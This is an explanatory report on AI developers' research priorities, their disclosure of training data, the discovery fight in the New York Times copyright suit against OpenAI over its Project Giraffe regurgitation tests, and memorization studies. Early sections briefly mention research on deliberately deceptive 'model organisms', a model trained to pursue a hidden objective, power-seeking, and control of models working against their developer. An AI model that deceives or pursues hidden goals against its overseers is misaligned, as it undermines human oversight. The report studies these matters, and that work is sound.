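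Thirty-one of the 80 concerned better ways to train models on human preferences. Another 19 were on interpretability, 10 on robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, and 9 on safety evaluations. That left 11 papers for everything else:

- three on whether models seek power and three on honesty
- two on unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model
- two on systems that are safe by design, for instance because of a mathematical proof
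- one on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise flawed in order to study the flaw
- none on risks from several AI systems interacting, and none on "control", meaning ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its developer.

Delaney and colleagues chose to count only pre-deployment research, so their figures cannot show that companies neglect work on released products. They also left out unlearning research aimed at privacy, the kind most relevant to memorized text.

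Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each kind of research. They considered its reputation, the regulations it faces or expects, and whether the work makes the product more useful. Training on human preferences does well on all three, since it makes a chatbot more polite and helpful. Research on power-seeking does badly, partly because the remedies might make a model worse at the long, independent tasks that customers will pay for. They expected model organisms, interacting systems, and safety by design to remain neglected.

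Their reason for including model organisms resembles the liability argument in economics. They wrote that a company may be more likely to lose a negligence case if it can be shown to have known how its products might be unsafe. Companies might also fear that vivid demonstrations of deceptive AI would lead to regulation. Anthropic has not behaved as this predicts. In 2025 it published an experiment in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and then had teams of researchers try to find that objective.

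One company's work doesn't refute the argument. The legal risk in this case was probably small, because a flaw that researchers build into a laboratory model is poor evidence that a product is defective. A memorization test, in contrast, measures the model the company sells.

Few newer counts single out companies. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) uses a corpus of AI safety papers that includes work from Anthropic, Google Research and Meta, but also from nonprofits such as Redwood Research and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. Totals for the whole corpus are therefore weak evidence about commercial pressure. The two older company-specific counts stop in July 2024 and March 2025, before most of the current generation of agents reached customers.

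### From a gap to a motive

A company may be researching a subject even when a study counts no papers from it. Google DeepMind had a team working on games and interacting agents, and had built a set of tests for whether agents cooperate. Delaney and colleagues recorded no papers from the company on this subject, partly because the titles lacked their search terms or the first author worked elsewhere. An earlier version of their study had also missed other papers because of a code error, which they corrected.

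Other work never becomes a paper. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the reports that a developer issues with a new model, although these contain tests for persuasion and misuse. Companies also keep some research internal, as OpenAI did with its tests for copied text until the newspapers' lawsuit. Delaney and colleagues suspect that robustness research is especially likely to go unpublished, for security reasons. Neither count shows whether a company with no papers on a topic hid its results or never studied the topic.

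Besides commercial incentives, Strauss and colleagues name "x-risk" ideology as a cause, meaning the belief that future AI systems might act on their own and cause a catastrophe. Someone who believes this will want to study a model before release, because the danger lies in what the model may do. The founders of all three leading developers cited such risks as a reason for starting their companies. Their companies' preference for alignment research over audits of released products could therefore come from sincere concern about these risks, which would produce the same paper counts as a profit motive.

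The smaller categories in Delaney's count help a little in separating the influence of worry about catastrophe from that of commercial incentives. If worry about catastrophe alone set the agenda, power-seeking should be among the largest subjects, but it had three papers, compared with 31 on the technique that helps the product most. Commercial incentives alone don't seem to explain the 19 interpretability papers, however. Anthropic wrote 12 of them, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect its own values and history, since all three companies face broadly similar commercial incentives. Both causes probably operate, in different proportions at different companies. The absence of work on control is weaker evidence, because the idea was new when the count ended.

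The researchers' positions deserve some weight too. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outsiders access to data on products in use, and a finding of neglect helps that case. One of the four, Tim O'Reilly, founded O'Reilly Media, which publishes technical books and has an interest in how developers use copyrighted text. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the work. None of this affects the counts, which others can check, but it may help explain the 96% claim. Strauss and colleagues also write that companies keep their logs private as "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure", an interpretation that their counts did not test.

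### Silence about training data

What developers disclose about training data is a better place to look for the effect of lawsuits, because anything they say may help a copyright owner. These disclosures also matter for safety research. If the questions in a safety test were in the training data, a model may pass by recalling the answers, and outsiders can't tell without knowing what the data contained.

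OpenAI used to disclose more about its training data. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed five sources of text and the weight given to each, though it identified two of them only as "Books1" and "Books2". Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the dataset, model size or computing power, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. The report did not mention copyright. OpenAI was already being sued over the code used to train the Copilot programming assistant, so legal advice may have played a part, but both stated reasons are plausible.

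Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on whether they disclose 100 pieces of information. In the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), ten developers averaged 20% on data. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies and splits data into two categories. Data acquisition covers where the data came from, such as the five largest licensed sources, and data properties covers characteristics such as the dataset's size and mix of languages.

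| | Data acquisition | Data properties | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 26% | 32% | 37% |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclose a good deal about risks and safeguards but very little about data. Fear of copyright suits may be part of the reason, though these scores can't show how much. Wan and colleagues say that the litigation discourages disclosure. But the two companies also scored zero on computing power, and disclosing the number of chips in a data centre wouldn't expose them to copyright suits. Secrecy towards competitors would explain the lack of disclosure in both areas.

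Wan and colleagues also think general pressures don't explain why IBM discloses everything about its data while Mistral and Midjourney disclose nothing. They attribute the variation to each company's choice. This conclusion may be hasty, since companies differ in their customers and probably in how likely they are to be sued. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that the four companies selling mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the others on data, computing power and other inputs. Business customers can insist on knowing where the data came from.

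The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and made others stricter. Fewer companies also cooperated, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74%. Some of the decline is real, because in a few cases a company stopped disclosing something it had disclosed before. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, but according to the paper, the scores were final by then and he had no further part in the project.

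No company in the index disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. This may be the omission that makes published safety results hardest to judge, and companies with very different legal exposure all made it.

The timing of safety disclosures matters as well as their content. Developers normally describe a model's tests and limits in a model card, which OpenAI calls a system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card weeks later, saying that the model had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying that it was not a frontier model. Neither explanation involves copyright, and a race to release models is a more obvious cause.

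### What disclosure laws have changed

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material, but they can comply without naming any books. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds no clear route to enforcement and predicts that the state will rely on its general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Breaches of the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act can cost 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. Even so, xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the California law in December 2025, arguing that it would expose trade secrets.

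The AI Act has a more specific rule, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which describes it as a "common minimal baseline". Developers must name the main public datasets and the web domains that supplied most text. *Just in time*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the template requires less detail about licensed data. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it for another year, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

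Compliance was poor at first. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that both models' cards described the training data only briefly, much as earlier models' cards had. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found five summaries from the whole industry by 12 January 2026. *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article by the same researchers in Tech Policy Press, says that open-source developers were leading. Mozilla, which promotes open source, had supported the researchers' work.

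More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. In *EU AI Act Training Transparency*, Maynard counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers by July 2026, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. He found none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. In August, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin reported a larger total in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The lab found pages from Anthropic and Mistral, but only after a lot of manual searching.

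The law has therefore produced documents that the largest developers had not published voluntarily, but these documents lack detail. Maynard points out that the template reports the size of the data in broad bands, which limits what anyone can learn from one summary, and an author still has no reliable way to find out whether her book was used.

*GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list kept by AIAL, shows Claude Opus 4.6 and several Google models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and the video generator Veo 3.1, as still lacking a summary that AIAL believes the law requires. Google had already filed one for Gemini 3 Pro. A company that feared what a summary might reveal would have most reason to withhold it for a flagship model, so Google's patchy filing suggests that the remaining gaps reflect the low priority of the paperwork more than a legal strategy.

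## What court records show: OpenAI's internal tests for copied text

A lawsuit can reveal some of what a company chose to leave out of its published papers and summaries. On 27 December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest financial backer, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT and that ChatGPT reproduced some of them for users. The Daily News and several other newspapers, the Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and the publisher Ziff Davis brought similar suits, which the federal court in Manhattan handles together. Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decides most of the disputes over evidence.

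Those disputes revealed that OpenAI had begun working on copied text before it launched ChatGPT. The fullest public account is a July 2026 brief in which the News Plaintiffs (2026), who are suing OpenAI, ask the court to punish it for hiding its tests. Redactions cover many of the brief's most important passages. The brief relies heavily on Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who testified under oath on the company's behalf, but almost none of his words are public. Readers mostly have the plaintiffs' paraphrase of sworn testimony, which is stronger evidence than a bare allegation but weaker than a transcript.

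### Project Giraffe before the lawsuit

The plaintiffs say Monaco testified that OpenAI began working on regurgitation in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's launch, and that the work led to a filter that could block copied text. OpenAI called the work Project Giraffe. The company says it was meant to stop its models from inadvertently reproducing copyrighted works, according to the New York Daily News' *Judge slams key OpenAI witness in copyright infringement case for ‘hazy recollections’* (2026). The Daily News is one of the plaintiffs, but it was reporting OpenAI's own description.

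The News Plaintiffs describe three sets of tools. The first searched the training data for their articles, and staff then dropped passages whose likelihood of being regurgitated by a model fell below a threshold. The second removed names and other personal details from ChatGPT conversations. The third ran tests that OpenAI called evaluations. The plaintiffs allege that these tests involved searching real conversations for specific content, but redactions hide exactly what the tests measured.

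OpenAI could have used the tools together to estimate how often users received copied text. A program could take a passage that the model was likely to recite and search people's conversations for the same run of words. Nothing in the public court records confirms that OpenAI did this. Early in 2026, its lawyer told Judge Wang that the analysis addressed a different question from the plaintiffs', though a "closely related" one. If OpenAI built the filter from the pruned list, the filter might also miss a passage that the company had considered the model unlikely to recite.

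OpenAI ran evaluations in May and June 2023, and by June it had assembled 78 million conversations without users' personal details. The Times had written to OpenAI shortly before to complain about unauthorised use of its articles, so legal worries may have prompted the evaluations. The work began a year earlier, so the letter can't have been what started it, although a company that trained on copyrighted text might have foreseen complaints.

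None of the results are public, so outsiders can't tell whether the evaluations found copied text in one conversation in a thousand or one in ten million.

### "A rare bug"

OpenAI responded to the lawsuit in a blog post on 8 January 2024. *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’* (Metz, 2024) reported that the company accused the Times of "not telling the full story" and called regurgitation a "rare bug". OpenAI did not say in the post how often regurgitation occurred.

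The word "rare" may have been accurate. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contained a copied passage (an invented figure). Most people would call that rare, yet OpenAI's set of 78 million conversations would contain 780 examples. Readers needed a rate to judge the claim, and OpenAI may already have had one from its evaluations the previous summer.

A low rate of copying in ordinary conversations would have been the obvious evidence for OpenAI's defence. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI's page on the case, describes the company's argument in February 2024 that the Times had manipulated its prompts to force ChatGPT to copy, and that people do not use the product that way.

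OpenAI's silence doesn't show that the figures were bad, because it had reason not to publish them whether they were high or low. In economic models of disclosure, people treat a company's silence as bad news only if they know it has a result. Few outsiders knew in early 2024 that OpenAI had run these tests, so it lost little by keeping quiet. Publishing a rate would also have given the Times a reason to demand the underlying data.

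The News Plaintiffs cite January 2025 testimony from another OpenAI witness that, soon after the Times sued, the company searched the logs of its API, the service that lets businesses build on its models. It was looking for the examples of copying that the Times had attached to its complaint. The plaintiffs present this as proof that OpenAI could search its logs when doing so might help its case.

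### What OpenAI told the court about searching

In February 2024, the Times asked OpenAI for documents on its use of Times articles in training. Over the next two years, OpenAI repeatedly told the court and the plaintiffs that the searches they wanted would be slow, expensive or beyond its existing tools. The table lists some of these statements with the plaintiffs' responses, which remain allegations.

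| Date | OpenAI's statement | The plaintiffs' answer |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024, at a hearing | It had no tools to search the training data "efficiently", and a search would take either side a very long time | Project Giraffe had already searched the training data for their articles |
| May 2025, sworn by Monaco | No existing system could search a large set of conversation logs for specific content | The Giraffe evaluations had required such searches |
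| June 2025, by email | The plaintiffs were "mistaken" to believe that a Giraffe dataset contained an analysis of regurgitation in real conversations | The dataset held the 78 million conversations assembled for the project |
| August 2025, sworn by Monaco | A sample of 20 million conversations was far larger than any he had cleared of personal details with the tool OpenAI planned to use | OpenAI had done this for 78 million conversations by June 2023 |

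Whether OpenAI's denial was truthful depends on what exactly it denied. In May 2025, Monaco was responding to a request to search all the logs that OpenAI still held. The plaintiffs themselves allege that the company had compressed tens of billions of conversations. The 78 million are less than 1% of that, and a tool that can search them might not be able to search the rest. A company could also have a slow search tool and truthfully say that it had no efficient one.

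The plaintiffs call distinctions like these "semantic gamesmanship". They point out that, under the official notes to the discovery rules, parties should not read requests hypertechnically. A narrow denial can be literally true and still mislead a judge about what evidence exists. The August 2025 statement is the hardest to reconcile with the earlier work, unless Monaco was referring only to what he had done himself with one particular tool.

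OpenAI disclosed the project's name in June 2024, when it included "Giraffe" in a list of search terms it sent the plaintiffs. By February 2025, the plaintiffs had seen a Giraffe document and a directory of source code, and were asking about specific datasets. They complain that it took another 14 months to get a straight account of what those datasets were for.

Because OpenAI had said that searching the training data would be as hard for it as for the plaintiffs, Judge Wang had the company set up a controlled room in San Francisco, where the plaintiffs' experts searched the data on OpenAI's laptops. In November 2024, the plaintiffs reported that OpenAI engineers had erased the experts' programs and results from one machine. OpenAI says that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive but lost no actual data.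 OpenAI also accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of how Times staff used OpenAI's models.

### The preservation order and the 20 million conversations

ChatGPT's output logs, which record users' conversations with it, are the best evidence of how often it reproduces articles in ordinary use. They are also essential for much research on deployed models. OpenAI routinely deleted some logs, for instance when users erased a chat or chose the "Temporary Chat" setting. In January 2025, the plaintiffs asked the court to make OpenAI keep the logs that contained their content. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to identify those logs. On 13 May, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete.

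The order covered chats that users had chosen to delete, and OpenAI fought it. The company said it had deleted conversations only under longstanding practices, which it had disclosed to the plaintiffs' lawyers more than 14 months earlier. OpenAI took its objection to Judge Stein on 3 June 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty under the order (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025).

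The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI took no steps to obey the order. They cite Monaco's testimony, but redactions again hide most of the answer. OpenAI denies a breach. Wang had not decided the question by February 2026, when she said at a hearing that "how and whether" OpenAI had complied was still an issue.

Meanwhile, the plaintiffs asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, but accepted 20 million as a first step after OpenAI objected to the technical burden. OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample. In a November letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) said it had offered to find the relevant conversations by n-gram matching, which looks for identical runs of words. Monaco had sworn in May that OpenAI would need to design a custom system for n-gram searches of its logs. OpenAI may have built one since, or the search may have been practical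 on a much smaller set.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, saying it knew of no court that had ordered "wholesale production of personal information at this scale", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). She refused, writing that OpenAI should not have spent time and money removing personal details from the whole sample if it had never meant to hand it over. Either OpenAI had changed its mind or it had never intended to produce the logs, she wrote, and neither possibility "bode well for OpenAI".

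In December, OpenAI (2025) argued to Judge Stein that the disclosure was far out of proportion to the needs of the case. It complained that Wang had minimised users' privacy concerns while calling them "sincere". Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. He considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose calls the government had wiretapped, because the users had voluntarily shared their conversations with OpenAI.

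By then, OpenAI had delivered a version of the sample with 19 billion redactions, made by an AI tool it had altered for the purpose. At a hearing, Judge Wang calculated that this averaged over a thousand redactions for each of the 15.4 million logs. She called the data "unusable" in a comment from the bench, not in a ruling on sanctions. OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version on 22 January.

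The plaintiffs say that OpenAI also changed the sample, replacing over a million conversations because it had deleted the originals and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Together, these replacements make up roughly 9% of the sample, though the plaintiffs put it at 10%. They also argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online. If so, the sample could understate how often the product copied news, but the figures that would show by how much are redacted.

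### Monaco's two depositions

The plaintiffs first questioned Monaco on 27 and 28 January 2026. Three days later, they asked the court to make OpenAI produce the Giraffe evaluations and the 78 million conversations. OpenAI objected that the conversations were unrepresentative, incomplete and useless to the case, and that they added nothing new because they came from the same body of data as the 20 million.

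Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Wang ordered OpenAI on 9 March to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against regurgitation. The number matches the 78 million plus a second set of 10 million that the plaintiffs describe. These logs show what the model gave users without the filter, while later logs show only the output that passed it.

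Wang's clearest findings against OpenAI concerned how it handled Monaco's first deposition. In one order, she found that a pattern of objections, and the answers he gave as a result, had "impeded, delayed and frustrated the fair examination" of the company. In another, on 7 April, she found that he was poorly prepared and gave the plaintiffs three and a half more hours to question him. She wrote that he had failed to answer "even the simplest questions", the New York Daily News reported. She did not find that the company had lied about its tests, and she said it was unclear why Monaco had testified so badly.

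Monaco testified again on 8 April, six weeks after the period for gathering evidence closed. Most of the known history of Project Giraffe comes from that testimony. It also led the plaintiffs to ask OpenAI again about the 78 million conversations. In May, OpenAI replied that the conversations had been available to them since April 2025, on the same machine as the training data.

If that is right, the plaintiffs could have found the conversations a year earlier, which weakens the claim that OpenAI concealed them. But OpenAI opposed producing them for part of that year, partly on privacy grounds. The plaintiffs conclude that OpenAI either left the set there without realising or buried it deliberately. They would also have needed a witness to explain what the files were, and OpenAI had not yet provided one.

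### Privilege and the later evaluations

The plaintiffs have obtained at least some of the Giraffe evaluations, but it is less clear what OpenAI tested after December 2023, or why. The plaintiffs asked the court to make OpenAI either produce the evaluations from after the litigation began or list them on a privilege log, which identifies the documents a party is withholding and gives its reasons. The court denied the request "without prejudice", so the plaintiffs may ask again. The court has not settled whether the later evaluations are privileged, and outsiders do not know how many exist.

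OpenAI's privilege log of August 2025 lists an item "prepared at the direction of" its current outside lawyers. The News Plaintiffs use the entry to argue that these lawyers knew about abilities that OpenAI was denying in court. The same wording would help OpenAI claim privilege for the item. The public version of the brief does not identify the item.

Project Giraffe's early start may weaken any claim that OpenAI can withhold documents about its tests because they were prepared for the lawsuit. Federal courts in New York generally do not protect a document from disclosure if the company would have created it in much the same form without the lawsuit. The plaintiffs contend that OpenAI used its search tools in the ordinary course of business. If OpenAI ran an evaluation in June 2023 and repeated it a year later, the repeat looks more like routine product testing than work for the defence.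 OpenAI could answer that its lawyers requested the later version or changed its design to suit the case. A judge would have to see the documents to decide.

The outcome matters for safety research because the best way to judge a filter is to compare test results from before and after it was introduced. If only the earlier tests can be disclosed in court, outsiders can learn how bad the problem was but not whether OpenAI fixed it. Even a good later result could stay hidden unless OpenAI waived privilege in order to use it.

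In a brief refiled in late 2025 with some passages newly unsealed, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI created filters and blocks to discourage them from collecting evidence, according to MLex's *News outlets file unsealed allegations that OpenAI discouraged evidence collection* (2025). A working filter stops a lawyer from extracting an article just as it stops an ordinary user, so its effect on the plaintiffs is weak evidence of OpenAI's motive. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had blocked only the articles named in the complaint, or only the accounts of people who worked for the plaintiffs.

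### The sanctions motion and OpenAI's answer

On 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to award them their legal and expert costs. They also asked it to find that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" use and regurgitation of their articles. If the court agreed, OpenAI could not dispute that finding and the jury would have to accept it. Ian Crosby, the Times's lead lawyer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that OpenAI had "lied" to the newspapers, the public and the court.

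OpenAI answered in mid-August, denying that it had violated the preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search for copyrighted material, Moreno (2026) reported for Law360. It accused the plaintiffs of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) summarises its argument that the plaintiffs had mischaracterised events and treated routine discovery practices as violations.

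OpenAI's earlier filings give some of the detail behind these denials, including that it told the plaintiffs' lawyers about its deletion practices in early 2024. A court order to keep chats that people had deleted intruded on users who had nothing to do with the case, though the judges considered it justified. OpenAI also has a good argument about the remedy. The plaintiffs now have more than 100 million conversations, so they could count the copied passages and present the total. Instead, they are asking the court to declare that the copying was substantial and systematic.

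The plaintiffs reply that those conversations can't settle the matter. The 88 million conversations predate the filter but include none in which ChatGPT looked up articles online. The 20 million do include some, but the plaintiffs consider that sample skewed. This is a reasonable objection to using the sample to estimate how often ChatGPT copied articles it looked up, but a weaker reason for not counting how often the model recited articles from its training, since the larger sets cover that.

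The public record shows no decision on the motion as of late November 2026. OpenAI's page on the case listed no sanctions ruling on 25 November, but the company chooses what to list and might leave out a defeat. The court had also not decided the main question, fair use, by 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

Lawsuits can also distort research done for plaintiffs. OpenAI says the plaintiffs' lawyers cited a key study without disclosing that they had funded it. According to the company, the court granted its motion to strike the study in October 2026, and the plaintiffs withdrew it.

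### What the September filings added

Previously redacted parts of the plaintiffs' fair use brief became public on 17 September 2026. They deal mainly with whether AI products replace journalism, which bears on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had written that the products were "largely substitutive" and posed an "existential threat" to publishers, Arab News reported.

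Microsoft had also measured part of this effect. Its data showed that people clicked through to the Times up to 93% less often from its Copilot assistant than from Bing search, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’*. The public learned through a lawsuit that Microsoft had measured this harm, which arises when people use a released product. The 93% figure is a maximum and the typical drop is unclear, but the finding is still more concrete than anything public from Project Giraffe.

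The most quoted documents came from Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science. In a memo that Tom's Hardware dates to January 2023, he predicted that millions of people would soon see the use of their work to train large models as an "astonishing theft". He also warned of a "doom loop", in which AI products damage the publishers whose writing they depend on, which then harms the models. A Microsoft spokesperson told Arab News that the comments were one employee's perspective, not a legal analysis.

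Hecht also used the phrase "accidental cover-up", but its context is uncertain, so it may not be direct evidence of suppressed research. Two Turkish outlets relayed it from a report in the New York Times, which is a party to the case. Yeni Şafak's *Microsoft staff warned of 'astonishing theft' in OpenAI training* connects the phrase to an attempt by OpenAI to "isolate" material from the Times and other plaintiffs. Anews' *OpenAI AI training called astonishing theft in unsealed documents* (2026) describes an attempt to "identify" such material.

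If OpenAI was isolating the publishers' text to remove or block it, Hecht may have worried that this would hide past copying. If it was only trying to identify the text, it is less obvious what it would have covered up. "Accidental" suggests that he was not accusing OpenAI of a deliberate cover-up. Neither outlet dates the phrase or explains how a Microsoft employee knew what OpenAI was doing. It would be a mistake to read the phrase as a description of Project Giraffe.

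In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs noted that authors suing OpenAI in the same court intended to file their own motion over OpenAI's "destruction of books-related data". This is an allegation, and its strength depends largely on whether OpenAI could already expect a lawsuit over books when it deleted the data. The loss could hinder research on memorization even if the deletion was lawful. Anyone can buy a copy of a novel and test whether a model recites it, but without the original data it is harder to establish which edition the model was trained on, or how many times.

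### Why OpenAI did not publish its results

The Times's lawsuit alone cannot explain OpenAI's silence, because the company worked on the problem for 19 months before the suit and published no results from Project Giraffe in that time. OpenAI could have feared a lawsuit earlier, since the suit over Copilot's training code was filed in November 2022 and the Times's letter arrived the following spring. For the first six months, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI was building a filter for its products, and companies rarely write papers about such work.

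By January 2024 the dull explanation is less convincing, because OpenAI was publicly claiming that the problem was rare. Privacy and security could justify withholding the conversations and the filter's design, but not the percentage showing how often ChatGPT repeated articles from its training data. A competitor might learn something from knowing which articles OpenAI had found there, but very little from that percentage.

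That leaves legal risk and reputation as the most likely reasons for withholding a figure after the suit began. Rijo reports that the publishers now assert 10.8 million works. At the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, statutory damages would be $8.1 billion, though OpenAI could seek to reduce the count because US law treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. Even a small fraction of $8.1 billion would be reason enough for a lawyer to advise against publishing a regurgitation rate.

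This is still an inference. No public document shows a researcher at OpenAI proposing to publish the results and a manager or lawyer refusing. Such a document would be much stronger evidence of distortion than OpenAI's silence. It's also possible that nobody at the company thought of the evaluations as research to publish.

The case counts against the simplest prediction from the economics of liability, that a company facing legal risk will avoid testing. OpenAI ran evaluations within weeks of receiving a complaint from the Times, and it needed them to know what its filter should block. Legal risk seems instead to have affected who could see the results. But a lawsuit can only uncover tests that a company ran, so the case cannot show whether OpenAI decided against others.

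Without the suit, the public would probably not know about Project Giraffe. But the suit has been slow and expensive, and after two and a half years, at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings, outsiders know that the tests took place but don't know the results.

The case may discourage other developers from collecting data that is useful for research. OpenAI removed personal details from 78 million conversations, which made them useful for studying its product, and a judge later ordered it to give them to its opponents. A cautious lawyer might advise another company not to assemble such a dataset. The sanctions motion could have the opposite effect. If the court accepts that missing or withheld logs justify a finding of "substantial and systematic" copying, a developer with a low rate of copying would be safer keeping records that prove it.

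## What memorization experiments show, and how courts have used them

OpenAI has kept its regurgitation figures private, but researchers have published measurements of memorization in other models since 2020. Many of these researchers worked at Google, which also faces copyright lawsuits. Lawyers on both sides now quote the measurements in court, often to support claims that the experiments did not test.

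### How researchers measure memorization

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the standard test, researchers take a passage of 100 tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. If it does, they call the passage extracted and treat this as evidence that the model memorized it. A failed test is weaker evidence that the model did not memorize the passage, because a longer opening might have worked.

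Models usually pick each token at random from a weighted list, so the same opening can lead to different continuations. Newer studies therefore calculate how likely the exact passage is. For 50 tokens, the probability is

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀,

where each term is the probability that the model gives to the correct token after all the earlier ones. The product shrinks quickly. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.5%, or one in 200 attempts. To reach 50%, the tokens must average more than 98%.

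In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) counted a passage as memorized if *p* was at least 0.1%. To check whether lucky guesses could reach that threshold, they tested Meta's Llama models on books published after the models' training had ended. In one of these books, a 2025 novel, the copyright notice and some popular quotations met the threshold, but *p* for every other passage was less than a trillionth of it.

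They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. The only parts of a Ta-Nehisi Coates book it reproduced were a few widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A model that recites a famous line from a book may have learned it elsewhere, so the recitation doesn't prove that the developer trained on the book.

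### What the early studies found

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left Google DeepMind in 2025, helped lead several of the first memorization studies. His main concern was privacy, not copyright. *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (Carlini, 2025) explains what lawyers can and cannot conclude from the studies.

The 2020 study examined GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards. The researchers checked 1,800 of its outputs by hand, searching the web for each one, and judged that 600 were memorized. They stopped there because they had shown that a model could leak its training data and saw little value in finding more examples.

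Six years later, *LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026) described the result as 604 extractions in more than 600,000 generations, a rate of about 0.1%. But the researchers had checked only 1,800 of those generations, and the rate among them was about one in three. They had picked the 1,800 as likely candidates, so that figure doesn't describe ordinary use either, and the study gives no general rate.

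A 2022 study compared models of different sizes and found three patterns:

- Larger models memorized more of their training data.
- Models were more likely to memorize text that appeared many times in the data.
- A longer opening made memorized text easier to recover.

Larger models are also better at guessing, so the researchers ran the same test on models trained on different data. The larger of those models did not reproduce more of the text, which ruled out better guessing as the explanation. Developers can use the finding about repetition by removing duplicates from their training data, which Stout writes can cut word-for-word memorization by a factor of ten.

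Carlini and others later showed that ChatGPT could still output training data after being further trained to follow instructions and behave well. It did so at a much higher rate than earlier models, and the researchers could not explain why. Almost all of the text was standard wording found on many websites, so the finding supports a warning about privacy but would be of little help to a novelist suing for copyright infringement.

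### How 109 images became 0.00006%

In 2023, Carlini and eight co-authors studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator that learns by reconstructing training images from noisy versions of them. They chose 350,000 training images that the model was especially likely to have memorized because the data contained many copies of them. They generated 500 pictures for each, 175 million in total, and found near-copies of 109 training images.

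A legal filing that Carlini quotes, which argues that generative models rarely copy, compares the 109 with the 175 million. The choice of denominator changes the result by a factor of 500:

109 ÷ 350,000 = 0.031%

109 ÷ 175,000,000 = 0.00006%

Carlini says that 350,000 is the correct number to cite. The researchers generated 500 pictures per image as a single test of whether the model had memorized it, so each image added at most one to the total, however many of the 500 were copies. If Stable Diffusion had memorized every image in the test, the filing's method would still have given a rate of only 0.2%.

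The 0.031% figure does not measure how often the model copies. The researchers chose heavily duplicated images, so the rate across all the training images may be lower. But they counted only almost pixel-for-pixel matches, so they would have missed altered versions that a court might still consider copies. They were also looking for private information, such as people's faces, rather than art.

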